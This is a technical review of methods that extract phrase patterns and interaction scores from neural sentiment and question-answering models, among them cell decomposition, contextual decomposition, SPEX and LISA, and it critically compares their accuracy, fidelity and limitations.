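The decomposition of the LSTM's output shows that the network in effect multiplies word scores. The product of the ratios for all the words in a review, each measured in that review, equals the network's ratio of probabilities. If phrases could be as long as a whole review, each review would become a phrase that occurs once, and the list of phrases would reproduce the LSTM's label for every text in the collection but be useless as a description. The classifier copies the network less exactly because it replaces a phrase's effect in the text at hand with its average effect elsewhere, and it labels the whole text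 using one phrase.

Cell-difference scores and cell decomposition scores both multiply to exactly the right total, so before pooling they would imitate the LSTM equally well. If the classifier imitates the LSTM better with one method's phrase list, that method's scores must lose less information when they are averaged and cut down to short phrases. This is useful for finding patterns, but it doesn't show that the scores are more accurate for a particular text. A score could correctly register that "worth" pushes towards "negative" after "not" and towards "positive" after "well", but pooling "worth" as a single word would still average the two effects together.

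### Adapting the method to questions about films

A review has one label, but a question about a film can have any of thousands of names as its answer. Murdoch and Szlam therefore treat each entity in an article as a separate yes-or-no decision about whether it answers the question. The LSTM already gives a probability for each decision, so words can be scored in the same way as for reviews.

The search for phrases changes in three ways. A pattern must end at the entity being evaluated, which suits a network that evaluates an entity from the words up to and including it. The placeholder ENT can match any entity, so "written by Hampton Fancher" and "written by Tab Murphy" count as occurrences of one pattern. The method also distinguishes patterns that begin at the start of an article from those that begin later.

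The classifier then searches only for patterns that favour "yes", because patterns that favour "no" would only identify entities that are not the answer. It returns the entity that matches the highest-ranked pattern. Murdoch and Szlam join each multi-word name into a single word beforehand, so the classifier can handle these names too.

For example, the answer to who wrote *Last of the Dogmen* appears in the article's opening, which describes a western adventure film "written and directed by tab murphy". The pattern "written by ENT" does not match because string matching allows no extra words, so the list needs a separate entry for "written and directed by ENT" or a shorter string such as "directed by ENT". The classifier also needs the question type, because "written by ENT" would give the wrong answer to a question about the director. Murdoch and Szlam present their patterns by question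 type, which suggests a separate list for each type. The LSTM has to infer the type from the words of the question, so the rules presumably have an advantage.

### What the lists contain

Murdoch and Szlam publish a selection of the top patterns found with cell decomposition. The table gives some of them.

| Network | Label or question type | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Positive | "hidden gem", "highly recommended!", "love love love this place" |
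| Yelp | Negative | "never go back there", "won't be back", "worst customer service ever" |
| Treebank | Positive | "well worth your time", "emotional wallop", "the whole family", "riveting documentary" |
| Treebank | Negative | "fart jokes", "tries too hard to be", "pretentious mess", "untalented artistes" |
| WikiMovies | Who wrote it? | "by journalist ENT", "film adapted from ENT", "written by ENT" |
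| WikiMovies | Who acted in it? | "that stars ENT", "western film starring ENT", "starring Ben Affleck" |

Most of these are phrases a person would also pick out, which Murdoch and Szlam count in favour of their method. This is weak evidence, partly because they chose which patterns to print.

The Yelp patterns are longer on average than the Treebank patterns, which Murdoch and Szlam attribute to the amount of data. A four-word phrase can recur many times in Yelp's 560,000 reviews. A phrase as specific as "untalented artistes" probably occurred only once or twice in the Treebank's 6,920 sentences, so it may be on the list more because there was no minimum count than because the network responds to it consistently. The name in "starring Ben Affleck" raises a similar doubt, because the general pattern "starring ENT" would cover it.

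### How accurate the rules are

Murdoch and Szlam built one list from each kind of word score and measured how often the resulting classifier gave the correct label or answer on the test data:

| Method | Yelp | Treebank | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% | 80.1% |
| Rules from cell decomposition | 86.5% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Rules from cell difference | 81.2% | 77.4% | 69.4% |
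| Rules from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.4% |

Half of the Yelp test reviews are positive, so guessing would get 50% of them right. The cell decomposition rules keep 81% of the LSTM's advantage over guessing, the cell-difference rules 69% and the gradient rules 33%. On WikiMovies, the cell decomposition rules are only a list of strings, yet they come within two points of the 76.2% that Miller and colleagues' memory network achieved by reading the same articles.

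Cell decomposition scores 1.2 points below cell difference on the Treebank, although Murdoch and Szlam write that it equals or outperforms cell difference. The gap is about 22 of 1,821 sentences, which could easily be chance. The overall pattern still makes sense, because cell difference ignores what the network forgets after reading a word, and a Yelp review, at 160 words on average, leaves much more room for forgetting than a Treebank sentence, which has 52 words at most. Murdoch and Szlam give a similar explanation, that longer texts offer more opportunities for false positives.

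The gradient rules do badly throughout the accuracy table, but they are a weak baseline because Murdoch and Szlam used the length of each word's gradient, which has no sign, and did not test gradient times input. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, compared the two methods on artificial medical records, where they knew which words determined each label. For an LSTM with 50 hidden units and 100-dimensional embeddings, an average of 50% of the words ranked highest by gradient times input were among those that determined the label, compared with 38% for the squared length of the gradient. The table therefore supports cell decomposition over one poor use of gradients, but does not show how it would compare with a better one.

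The WikiMovies totals also conceal large differences between kinds of question:

| The question asks for | LSTM | Cell decomposition | Cell difference | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film, given its writer | 88% | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| A film, given its director | 84% | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| The year of a film | 89% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| The director of a film | 88% | 86% | 85% | 45% |
| The writer of a film | 86% | 79% | 72% | 63% |
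| The genre of a film | 72% | 65% | 42% | 21% |
| The tags of a film | 58% | 44% | 30% | 6% |

When the question gives a person and asks for a film, the choice of word score hardly matters, likely because the system has mostly narrowed down the answer before the LSTM runs. It first fetches the articles that mention the rarest entity in the question, which will often be the person's name, and each article opens with the title of its film. A pattern that selects the entity at the start of the article would then usually give the right answer, and any of the scores could be used to find it.

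Cell decomposition scores higher than cell difference by 23 points on genre questions, 14 on tags and 7 on writers. On the other ten of the 13 question types, the two methods are within two points of each other, so most of cell decomposition's overall advantage of nearly five points comes from these three types. All three lists score 67% on questions about how popular a film is and 25% on questions about how well rated it is. Every published figure for these two types is a multiple of one twelfth, so there may have been only a dozen or so questions of each.

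### Accuracy and fidelity

All of these figures compare the rules with the correct answers. Measuring how well the rules imitate the LSTM, known as fidelity, requires comparing them with the LSTM's own output, which Murdoch and Szlam do not report. Their claim that the rules approximate the WikiMovies LSTM with less than 6% error refers to the difference between two accuracies, 80.1% and 74.3%. Two systems can have similar accuracies while making mistakes on different questions.

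The accuracies do put limits on fidelity. Let $a$ be the LSTM's accuracy, $b$ the accuracy of the rules, and $x$ the share of texts that both get right. With two classes, they also agree whenever both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = x + (1 - a - b + x) = 1 - a - b + 2x$$

The overlap $x$ is largest when the rules are right only on texts the LSTM also gets right, which gives $x = b$. It is smallest when the two never make a mistake on the same text, which gives $x = a + b - 1$. Agreement must therefore lie between $a + b - 1$ and $1 - (a - b)$. For WikiMovies the argument needs a small change, because two wrong answers can be different names. The results for the cell decomposition rules are:

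| Dataset | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Treebank | 63.5% | 88.9% |
| WikiMovies | 54.4% | 94.2% |

Based on the published accuracies, the rules could agree with the WikiMovies LSTM on anywhere from just over half of the questions to 94% of them. The true figures are probably well above the minimum, because some texts are hard for any system, but we cannot tell from the accuracies alone how far above.

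A model can often agree with the network without copying how it works. Zhang and colleagues' phrase-counting model was trained without any access to the LSTM. It was right on 95.6% of the Yelp test reviews and the LSTM on 95.3%, so the two must agree on at least 90.9%. The rules extracted from the LSTM can agree with it on at most 91.2%. The phrase-counting model therefore matches the LSTM about as well as the extracted rules possibly could, and perhaps much better. A more revealing test would look at the 4.7% of reviews, about 1,800, that the LSTM gets wrong. A faithful copy should repeat these mistakes, whereas an accurate classifier that works differently will often get these reviews right.

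Later work on extracting rules does report fidelity. For example, *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) computes it with the usual accuracy measures, but uses the original model's prediction in place of the correct label. Its method did not select rules for fidelity, and the paper suggests that doing so might improve the scores. Selecting for fidelity might also help Murdoch and Szlam's method, which ranks phrases by average contribution and never checks during the search whether a phrase leads to the LSTM's label.

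In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) extracted rules from a simpler network that sorts newsgroup posts into four scientific subjects. The network scored 0.82 against the correct subjects, and the rules scored 0.80 against the network. These scores are easy to confuse, but only the second measures fidelity, or how well the rules imitate the network. Both are macro F-scores, which combine two rates for each class and average the results over the classes. For fidelity, the network agreed with 95% of the rules' assignments, but the rules reproduced only 69% of the network's assignments. The 0.80 is a best case, because the researchers tried many settings and kept the rules with the highest score.

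Sushil and colleagues (2020) came closest to supplying the missing figure for sentiment. They trained an LSTM on the Treebank with the same embedding and memory sizes as Murdoch and Szlam's, and extracted 87 rules from it. These rules combine several skipgrams (word sequences that may have gaps). The LSTM was 84.1% accurate and the rules were 71% accurate. The rules' fidelity was 80.2, again as a macro F-score in percent, so they predicted the network's output better than the sentiment itself.

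If we treat 80.2% as a rough rate of agreement, the formula above implies that the rules and the LSTM were both right on about 68% of sentences and both wrong on about 12.5%. Since the LSTM was wrong on 15.9%, the rules repeated roughly four fifths of its mistakes, about the same proportion as for its correct answers. We would want this from an imitation, and accuracy alone does not show it.

However, these rules depend on how important a phrase was to the LSTM in that text, not just on whether the phrase is present. Importance is measured on a scale from strongly against to strongly for the class that the LSTM predicted. For example, one rule labels a sentence "negative" if "bad ." counted strongly in favour of the prediction. In a sentence that the LSTM considers positive, "bad ." would normally count against the prediction, so the rule would not apply. The importance levels therefore reveal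 part of the network's answer.

Results on artificial medical records suggest how much this can matter. A record counts as septic if it contains an infection and at least two of six signs of inflammation, none of them negated. For one LSTM, two rules reached a fidelity of 99.97%, while 26 rules that could use only the presence of phrases reached 83.2%. Two rules could probably cover so many combinations only because the levels already reflected the network's decision. Imitating the network is harder for Murdoch and Szlam's rules, which use only the text.

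Moderate fidelity also doesn't guarantee that the rules are meaningful. Sushil and colleagues also applied an earlier method, Anchors, to the Treebank LSTM, and it produced ten single-word rules with a fidelity of 70.3. Under these rules, a sentence is negative if it contains "the" and positive if it contains "a".

These later results don't measure how closely the original rules imitate their LSTM. Murdoch and Szlam's cell-based rules were 10 to 11 points less accurate than their LSTM, compared with 13 points for the 2020 rules, but the LSTMs and the kinds of rule differ. Sushil and colleagues note that they could not compare the methods directly because Murdoch and Szlam's implementation is not openly available. The published formulas should be enough for someone to rebuild the method, apart from details such as the minimum count, and count how often the rules agree with the LSTM.

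### Where the lost accuracy goes

On the Treebank, the LSTM is right and the cell decomposition rules are wrong on at least 11.1% of the test sentences, or about 200. Murdoch and Szlam take these cases as a sign that the LSTM has learned relationships that the phrases do not capture. That must be part of the explanation, but simple word counts suggest it is less than half.

A Naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, is 82.6% accurate on the Treebank, according to earlier results that Murdoch and Szlam quote. It recovers 6.4 points of the 11.1-point gap between the rules and the LSTM without any knowledge of how words combine. Murdoch and colleagues got a similar result with a linear model that adds up word vectors, which reached 83.2% against 87.2% for their LSTM. On Yelp, Zhang and colleagues' word-counting model was right on 92.2% of reviews (a 7.76% error rate),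 which recovers 5.7 points of an 8.8-point gap. The phrase-counting models recovered most or all of the gap.

The counting models add up evidence from the whole text, while the extracted rules stop at the first match. Some of the loss must therefore come from how the classifier uses its phrases, not from the phrases themselves. We can't say exactly how much, because the counting models also benefit from weights fitted directly to the correct labels. One could separate the two effects by keeping Murdoch and Szlam's phrase list and scores but multiplying the scores of all the phrases that match. They do not report such an experiment.

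The rules mislabelled some Treebank sentences that the LSTM labelled correctly. One describes a film as a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". The rules call it negative because of "mess", despite the three admiring adjectives beside it. Another complains of a dull and strange reading of a classic "whose witty dialogue is treated with a baffling casual approach". The rules call it positive because of "witty dialogue", despite "boring" and "baffling" in the same sentence. A third mentions a "happy ending" only to call it less plausible than the rest of the film. A classifier that weighed all the words might have labelled at least the first two correctly.

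In a fourth, more difficult example, the rules label a sentence positive because it contains the pattern "is a great". The sentence calls something "a great subject for a movie, but Hollywood has squandered the opportunity". The pattern stops just before the noun, so it matches both a great subject and a great film. Adding up the other words would help a little, since "squandered" is negative. But a reader knows the sentence is negative mainly because of "but", which makes the second half count for more than the first. Averaging over many reviews would not reveal this effect, because "but" has no fixed sentiment of its own. Its effect depends on the words on either side, so finding it requires a method that scores a phrase together with its surroundings.

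## How do methods that score whole phrases capture negation and contrast?

The phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative in a restaurant review, although "favorite" on its own is positive. Murdoch and colleagues used gradient times input, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and cell decomposition to score the words of this phrase in a Yelp review. All four methods rated "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative.

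In "used to be my favorite", the words "used to be" influence what the network writes to its memory at "favorite", but cell decomposition credits all of it to "favorite". The score for "favorite" therefore includes the sentiment of the surrounding words. Leave-one-out scores "favorite" as negative because deleting it removes the complaint and makes the review less negative. The word scores may still add up to a sensible total for the phrase, but they don't show whether the network treated "my favorite" as praise and then reversed it.

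### Splitting the memory in two

Murdoch and colleagues' alternative, contextual decomposition, scores a phrase of any length directly. Once we have picked a phrase, the method splits every hidden state and cell state into a part due to that phrase alone and a part that involves other words:

$$h_t = h_t^{\text{ph}} + h_t^{\text{rest}}, \qquad c_t = c_t^{\text{ph}} + c_t^{\text{rest}}$$

All four parts start at zero. At the end of the text, the class score splits in the same way, into $W_j h_T^{\text{ph}}$ and $W_j h_T^{\text{rest}}$. The first is the phrase's score.

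The difficulty is getting the split through $\tanh$ and $\sigma$, because the $\tanh$ of a sum is not the sum of the $\tanh$s. Cell decomposition adds the words in reading order, which favours the earlier of two equal words. Here the terms have no natural order, since one of them is everything from outside the phrase, so the method averages over all the orders. With two terms $y_1$ and $y_2$, the share of $y_1$ is

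$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

Suppose "my favorite" contributes 1.0 to one coordinate of the memory and the rest of the text contributes −1.5. Adding "my favorite" first raises $\tanh$ from 0 to 0.76, while adding it second raises $\tanh$ from −0.91 to −0.46, a gain of 0.44. Its share is the average of the two gains, 0.60. The same calculation gives the rest of the text a share of −1.06, and the two shares add up to exactly $\tanh(-0.5)$, or about −0.46. The share of "my favorite" is therefore positive even though the total is negative.

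Each gate has four terms inside its $\sigma$: the current word, the phrase's part of the previous hidden state, the rest's part of it, and the bias. For the input gate,

$$i_t = L_\sigma(W_i x_t) + L_\sigma(V_i h_{t-1}^{\text{ph}}) + L_\sigma(V_i h_{t-1}^{\text{rest}}) + L_\sigma(b_i)$$

Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always put the bias first, which leaves six orders for the other three terms. The new content $g_t$ splits in the same way, with $\tanh$ in place of $\sigma$.

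The LSTM then multiplies $i_t$ by $g_t$, and expanding the product gives a cross-term for every pair of sources. The current word counts as part of the phrase if it belongs to the phrase, and as part of the rest otherwise. The method assigns the cross-terms as follows:

| | Content from the phrase | Content from the bias | Content from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate from the phrase** | phrase | phrase | rest |
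| **Gate from the bias** | phrase | rest | rest |
| **Gate from the rest** | rest | rest | rest |

Multiplying a phrase's contribution by a bias adds no information about other words, because the bias is the same in every text. Suppose "used to be" sets the gate and "favorite" supplies the content. When we score "favorite" alone, the method assigns their product to the rest of the text, which keeps the influence of "used to be" out of the word's score. When we score "used to be my favorite", it assigns the product to the phrase.

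The method treats the forget gate similarly. It multiplies the phrase's part of the memory by the phrase and bias parts of the gate and credits the result to the phrase. It credits all other products to the rest of the text. After the last word, the method splits $\tanh(c_T)$ into two shares and multiplies each by the whole output gate. Murdoch and colleagues also tried splitting the output gate, but this did not improve the results.

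Contrast can also show up in the forget gate. Suppose the clause before a "but" has left 0.8 in the memory. The bias alone would set the forget gate to 0.9, and "but" contributes −0.7, lowering it to 0.2, so the network keeps 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The clause scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 alone and 0.16 together with "but". The difference of −0.56 is the effect of "but" on the clause. When "but" is scored by itself, contextual decomposition gives it no more credit for clearing the memory than cell decomposition does, because that memory came from other words.

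This precision requires more computing time because each phrase needs its own pass, which takes about as long as a run of the network. A 40-word text contains 820 phrases, and a Yelp review of average length contains almost 13,000. Murdoch and colleagues limited their Yelp analysis to a random subset of texts with at most 40 words.

### Tests on words and on dissenting phrases

Murdoch and colleagues first checked whether contextual decomposition gives sensible scores to single words. They compared each method's scores with the weights of a logistic regression, on the grounds that these weights usually rank sentiment words in a reasonable order. The table shows the correlations:

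| Method | Treebank | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

Contextual decomposition leads on the Treebank, narrowly ahead of integrated gradients, but cell decomposition leads on Yelp. The comparison relies on a logistic regression on single words, which cannot represent negation, so a method that perfectly described how an LSTM handles "not" would have no advantage. To make integrated gradients work, Murdoch and colleagues used strings of full stops as the baseline and rescaled the scores for each review, but they still had to exclude about 6% of the Yelp reviews because of numerical problems.

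A more demanding test used the Treebank's phrase labels. The researchers looked for reviews in which a phrase making up between one third and two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. In one example, a reviewer finds it easy to love the actress Robin Tunney, "but it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". A good method should score the positive phrases above the negative ones, even though each appears in a review of the opposite sentiment.

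A one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how well each method's scores separate negative phrases from positive ones. It is the largest difference, across all possible cut-offs, between the share of negative phrases that score below the cut-off and the share of positive phrases that do. For example, if 85% of negative phrases but only 11% of positive ones scored below some cut-off, the statistic would be at least 0.74. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0.

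The zero means that no cut-off had a larger share of the negative phrases below it than of the positive ones. Murdoch and colleagues report that the two distributions were reversed, which is worse than failing to tell the groups apart. Cell decomposition's scores mostly reflected the review as a whole, so a long positive phrase in a negative review tended to score lower than a long negative phrase in a positive review.

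If a phrase's score absorbs the sentiment of the surrounding text, a neutral phrase that is common in bad reviews can end up in the negative phrase list that Murdoch and Szlam built from cell decomposition. The phrase would still predict the label, so including it might not hurt the rule-based classifier and could even help it. But the list would be weaker evidence of how the network responds to the phrase itself.

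The zero is weaker evidence about short phrases. In a 30-word sentence, the test phrases would be 10 to 20 words long, but Murdoch and Szlam's patterns have at most five words. The test also selected phrases that contradict the review, whereas most occurrences of "worst customer service ever" presumably agree with the reviews they appear in.

The closest evidence on short phrases comes from a separate Yelp test of strongly positive or negative phrases, up to five words long, that contain a part with strongly opposite sentiment, such as "favorite" in "used to be my favorite". Contextual decomposition clearly separated the scores of the positive and negative parts, while every other method, including cell decomposition, gave them nearly identical distributions. Murdoch and colleagues show this only in plots. The problem affects the scores of the parts rather than the score of a whole phrase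 such as "not worth the money", which includes the effect of "not" whichever word receives the credit. The score of a shorter entry such as "my favorite" is more likely to be misleading, but only in reviews where something like "used to be" comes before it.

### Negation as an interaction

With phrase scores, we can ask how much a combination adds beyond its parts. Murdoch and colleagues searched the Treebank's training sentences for phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation, such as "isn't very interesting" or "isn't a bad film". For each one they computed

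$$\text{interaction} = \text{score(whole phrase)} - \text{score(negation)} - \text{score(negated part)}$$

In this invented example, positive scores favour "positive". Suppose "isn't" scores −0.5, "very interesting" scores 2.0 and the whole phrase scores −1.0. The interaction is the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts, or −1.0 + 0.5 − 2.0 = −2.5. If "a bad film" scores −1.8 and "isn't a bad film" scores 0.4, the interaction is 0.4 + 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.7. "Isn't" has the same score in both phrases, but its interaction with the words that follow is negative in the first and positive in the second. A method that scores a phrase by adding up its words would always give an interaction of zero, so leave-one-out was the only rival method that could be included in this comparison.

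Contextual decomposition clearly separated the two kinds of negation, and the interactions for both lay at the outer edges of the distribution for short phrases in general. With leave-one-out, the two kinds overlapped noticeably around zero. These results, too, appear only as a plot. The results are good evidence that the LSTM handled negation words systematically, rather than just treating "not" as mildly negative. But the phrases came from the training set, so the experiment doesn't show that the network would handle "not worth the detour" if it had never seen it.

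The vectors $h_T^{\text{ph}}$ offer weak evidence of a more general pattern. Murdoch and colleagues averaged them for each word and two-part combination, then looked for the nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", although neither shares a word with it. These are a few selected examples, and two phrases can be neighbours in a sentiment network just because both are mildly positive.

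There is less evidence on contrast than on negation. The long-phrase test shows that a positive clause can keep a positive score in a negative review, but Murdoch and colleagues did not compute interactions for "but" as they did for "not".

### Growing a tree of phrases

A long sentence contains far too many phrases to show to a reader. In *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition, which selects some of them and arranges them in a tree. For text it works like this:

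1. Score every word by contextual decomposition and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take the highest-ranked entry, along with any others within a set margin of it, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these phrases by one neighbouring word to make new candidates.
4. Rank each candidate by its score minus the score of the phrase it grew from, and add it to the queue.
5. Repeat until the tree includes every word.

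In one illustration, "very" joins "good" to make a strongly positive phrase, and then "not" joins "very good" and makes the whole phrase negative. The tree of these combinations shows the order in which the meaning builds up, which a single score for "not very good" cannot show.

The ranking in step 4, as Singh and colleagues describe it, doesn't isolate interactions, because it includes the added word's own score. If "film" scores 0 and both "great" and "great film" score 1.5, extending "film" to "great film" raises the score by 1.5 even though the two words don't interact. To check whether a branch reflects an interaction, we have to subtract the scores of both parts from the score of the whole phrase, as in the negation experiment.

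The trees can help locate a mistake. Singh and colleagues give the example of a review that their LSTM wrongly labelled positive, which says that a great ensemble cast can't lift a film out of the ordinary. The network correctly scored the praise for the cast as positive and the rest of the sentence as negative, but went wrong when it combined them. A ranked list of phrases would not have revealed this mistake, because the scores for both halves were correct.

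They also averaged each phrase's score over all the trees it appears in, using the trees from the Treebank's validation sentences. The top negative phrases included "bleak and desperate" and "ultimately a pointless endeavor". This is close to Murdoch and Szlam's procedure, with better scores and no five-word limit, but longer phrases make the problem of rare phrases worse. Some of the top phrases have 15 words and almost certainly occur only once, so their "average" is a score from a single sentence.

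### Phrase scores still depend on context

Contextual decomposition aims to isolate what a phrase contributes on its own, but it does not entirely succeed. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, point out that the formula for dividing up the $\tanh$ output still depends on the rest of the text. In the earlier example, "my favorite" contributed 1.0 to the memory and got a share of 0.60 when the rest contributed −1.5. With the same contribution of 1.0, its share would be 0.76 if the rest contributed nothing and 0.42 if the rest contributed +1.5.

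Their remedy is to average over contexts. A language model trained on the same texts proposes new words to put around the phrase, and the method measures the phrase's effect in each version. In the simpler of their two algorithms, sampling and occlusion, the score of a phrase $p$ is

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ s(\text{text with context } k) - s(\text{the same text with } p \text{ blanked out}) \big]$$

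The experiments used $K = 20$ samples and replaced 10 words around the phrase. The other algorithm, sampling and contextual decomposition, does the averaging inside the network, each time the phrase's contribution passes through a nonlinear function.

Sampling also helps with phrases that occur in only one review, such as "soggy samosa", because the language model can generate 20 artificial occurrences. This requires 40 runs of the network per phrase, and the result depends on how realistic the generated contexts are.

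Jin and colleagues tested the methods on LSTMs and on BERT, a transformer released in 2018. They compared word scores with the weights of a linear model, as Murdoch and colleagues had done, and compared phrase scores with the Treebank's human ratings. The table gives some of the correlations, along with those for a simple baseline in which the network reads the phrase alone.

| Method | Treebank LSTM, words | Treebank LSTM, phrases | Yelp LSTM, words | Treebank BERT, phrases |
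|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Agglomerative version | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Phrase alone as input | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On the LSTMs, feeding the model only the phrase beats contextual decomposition in all three columns and nearly matches the sampling methods on phrases. Sampling makes a substantial difference only on BERT.

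The baseline does well partly because the Treebank's raters judged each phrase without seeing the rest of the sentence, which favors scores that ignore context. The baseline ignores context completely, so it cannot show what the network did with "my favorite" in a particular review. Murdoch and colleagues' test of dissenting phrases has the same bias, and they did not include this baseline.

Averaging over contexts is useful for describing how a network treats a phrase in general, and Jin and colleagues accept that it makes their scores global rather than local. They also used the scores to extract a pattern from an LSTM that identifies relationships between people. The words "a sister," followed by a placeholder for a person, pushed the network towards "siblings", much as "written by ENT" pushed the film network towards a name. Contextual decomposition did not find this pattern in the example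 they show.

### Word interactions in large language models

Some newer methods work with any model because they need only its outputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) begins with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words rate both "never" and "fails" as positive. The table shows how this can happen, using invented sentiment scores for versions of the sentence with one or both words masked.

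| Words left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −2 |
| Both | 3 |

Adding "never" lowers the score by 2 if "fails" is hidden and raises it by 5 if "fails" is visible, an average of +1.5. The same average for "fails" is +0.5. Both averages are positive, although each word lowers the score when the other is hidden. The interaction is 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = 7, much larger than either average. The negation experiment used the same kind of subtraction, but here the sentence with both words hidden has a score of 1, which we have to add back.

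With $n$ words there are $2^n$ ways to mask a text, so nobody can try them all. SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one coefficient for each possible group of words:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of masked words, and $F(T)$ measures how much the words in $T$ matter as a group. In the example, the coefficient for "never" and "fails" together is a quarter of the interaction, or 1.75. The method assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves few words. To find them, it uses techniques from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. The chosen masks sort the coefficients into buckets, ideally with at most one large coefficient in each. Systematic changes to the masks then flip the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that identifies its words.

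Kang and colleagues used this method, SPEX, on inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. It reproduced the model's outputs on masked texts up to 20% better than single-word methods did. Unlike the phrase methods, it can find interactions between words that aren't adjacent. In one case study, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SPEX found that a strong interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. If so, this word pattern is much like those in the review networks, but a single prompt can't establish that the model relies on it generally.

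SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by using a pattern in the interactions. When a group of words mattered, the groups left after dropping one of its words usually mattered too. This held more than 80% of the time in 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. ProxySPEX trains an ensemble of decision trees, which learn such nested structure well, to predict the model's output from the mask, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It works less well when a group matters but its subsets do not. Agglomerative contextual decomposition has a similar weakness because it builds phrases one word at a time.

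SPEX and ProxySPEX both learn from randomly masked text. ProxySPEX's masks hide about half the words on average, so a high score shows that the interactions predict the model's behaviour on heavily masked text, which may differ from its behaviour on an intact review. The models tested were modest: DistilBERT for sentiment, versions of Llama 3 with 3 or 8 billion parameters for questions, and GPT-4o mini for the trolley problem. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, list SPEX among the methods that struggle with parts of their proposed evaluation standard. That standard includes testing on at least dozens of tasks, whereas SPEX was tested on three datasets and ProxySPEX on four. Yu co-authored both methods and contextual decomposition.

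For models that write text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the output to be explained could be the next token, a whole sequence or the correctness of an answer, and that the choice matters. SPEX uses the probability that the model would produce its original answer again, so it explains why the model gave that particular wording, which isn't quite the same as why it reached that conclusion.

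*PolySAE* (2026) looks for interactions between features inside a language model. It extends sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features, with terms for pairs of features that occur together. Some of these pairs correspond to compound words and multi-word phrases. GPT-4o mini rated how well each of 70,000 pairs matched the concept suggested by combining its two features, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. Because the same features recur across a collection of texts, the result is closer to a general description than an explanation of one prompt. However, the ratings only measure whether a pair makes sense, not whether the model's answers depend on it.

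SPEX and ProxySPEX explain one input at a time, so listing recurring patterns would mean repeating the analysis on many texts and checking which interacting groups of words recur. Even at the lowest setting Butler and colleagues tested, a 256-word review takes 4,096 runs of the model, so 10,000 such reviews would take about 41 million runs. Cell decomposition leaks, but it would need only 10,000 runs for the same reviews.

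## What other methods find recurring patterns, and do they work on newer models?

Murdoch and Szlam's phrase search needs an LSTM's gates, so it cannot run on a transformer or on a model whose internals are hidden. Most of the alternatives need only the model's outputs, which makes them easier to apply to newer models. These methods differ in the kinds of patterns they find and in how thoroughly researchers have tested them.

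### The point where the probability jumps

*LISA* (Gupta and Schütze, 2018) studies relation classification, in which a recurrent network picks one of 19 relations, such as cause and effect, between two marked nouns in a sentence. Its method, example-to-pattern transformation, feeds the trained network increasingly long beginnings of a sentence and records the probability of the correct relation each time. When the probability first reaches 0.5, the method returns the last n words of that beginning (an n-gram) as the pattern.

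One of their examples is "demolition was the cause of terror". Tags mark where each noun begins and ends, and the network reads them as extra words. It also receives each word together with its two neighbours, so the input up to "cause" already includes "of".

| Beginning ends at | Next item, also visible | Probability of cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| demolition | closing tag | 0.25 |
| was | the | 0.30 |
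| the | cause | 0.35 |
| cause | of | 0.39 |
| of | opening tag of second noun | 0.77 |
| opening tag | terror | 0.98 |
| terror | closing tag | 1.00 |

The probability jumps from 0.39 to 0.77 when the opening tag is added, so the pattern is "cause of" plus that tag. Gupta and Schütze attribute the jump to "of", but "of" was already in the input one step earlier. The probability may have risen mainly because the tag showed that the second noun comes right after "cause of".

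Gupta and Schütze tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7 and chose 0.5 because its patterns looked best. All of these thresholds give the same pattern for this sentence, while 0.8 would give the opening tag with "of" and "terror" on either side. The right threshold also depends on the number of classes. With 19 relations, an even guess gives each about 0.05, so 0.5 is far above chance. A two-class sentiment network may be near 0.5 before it processes any words, so it would need a higher threshold. Gupta and Schütze suggest sentiment analysis as a future application.

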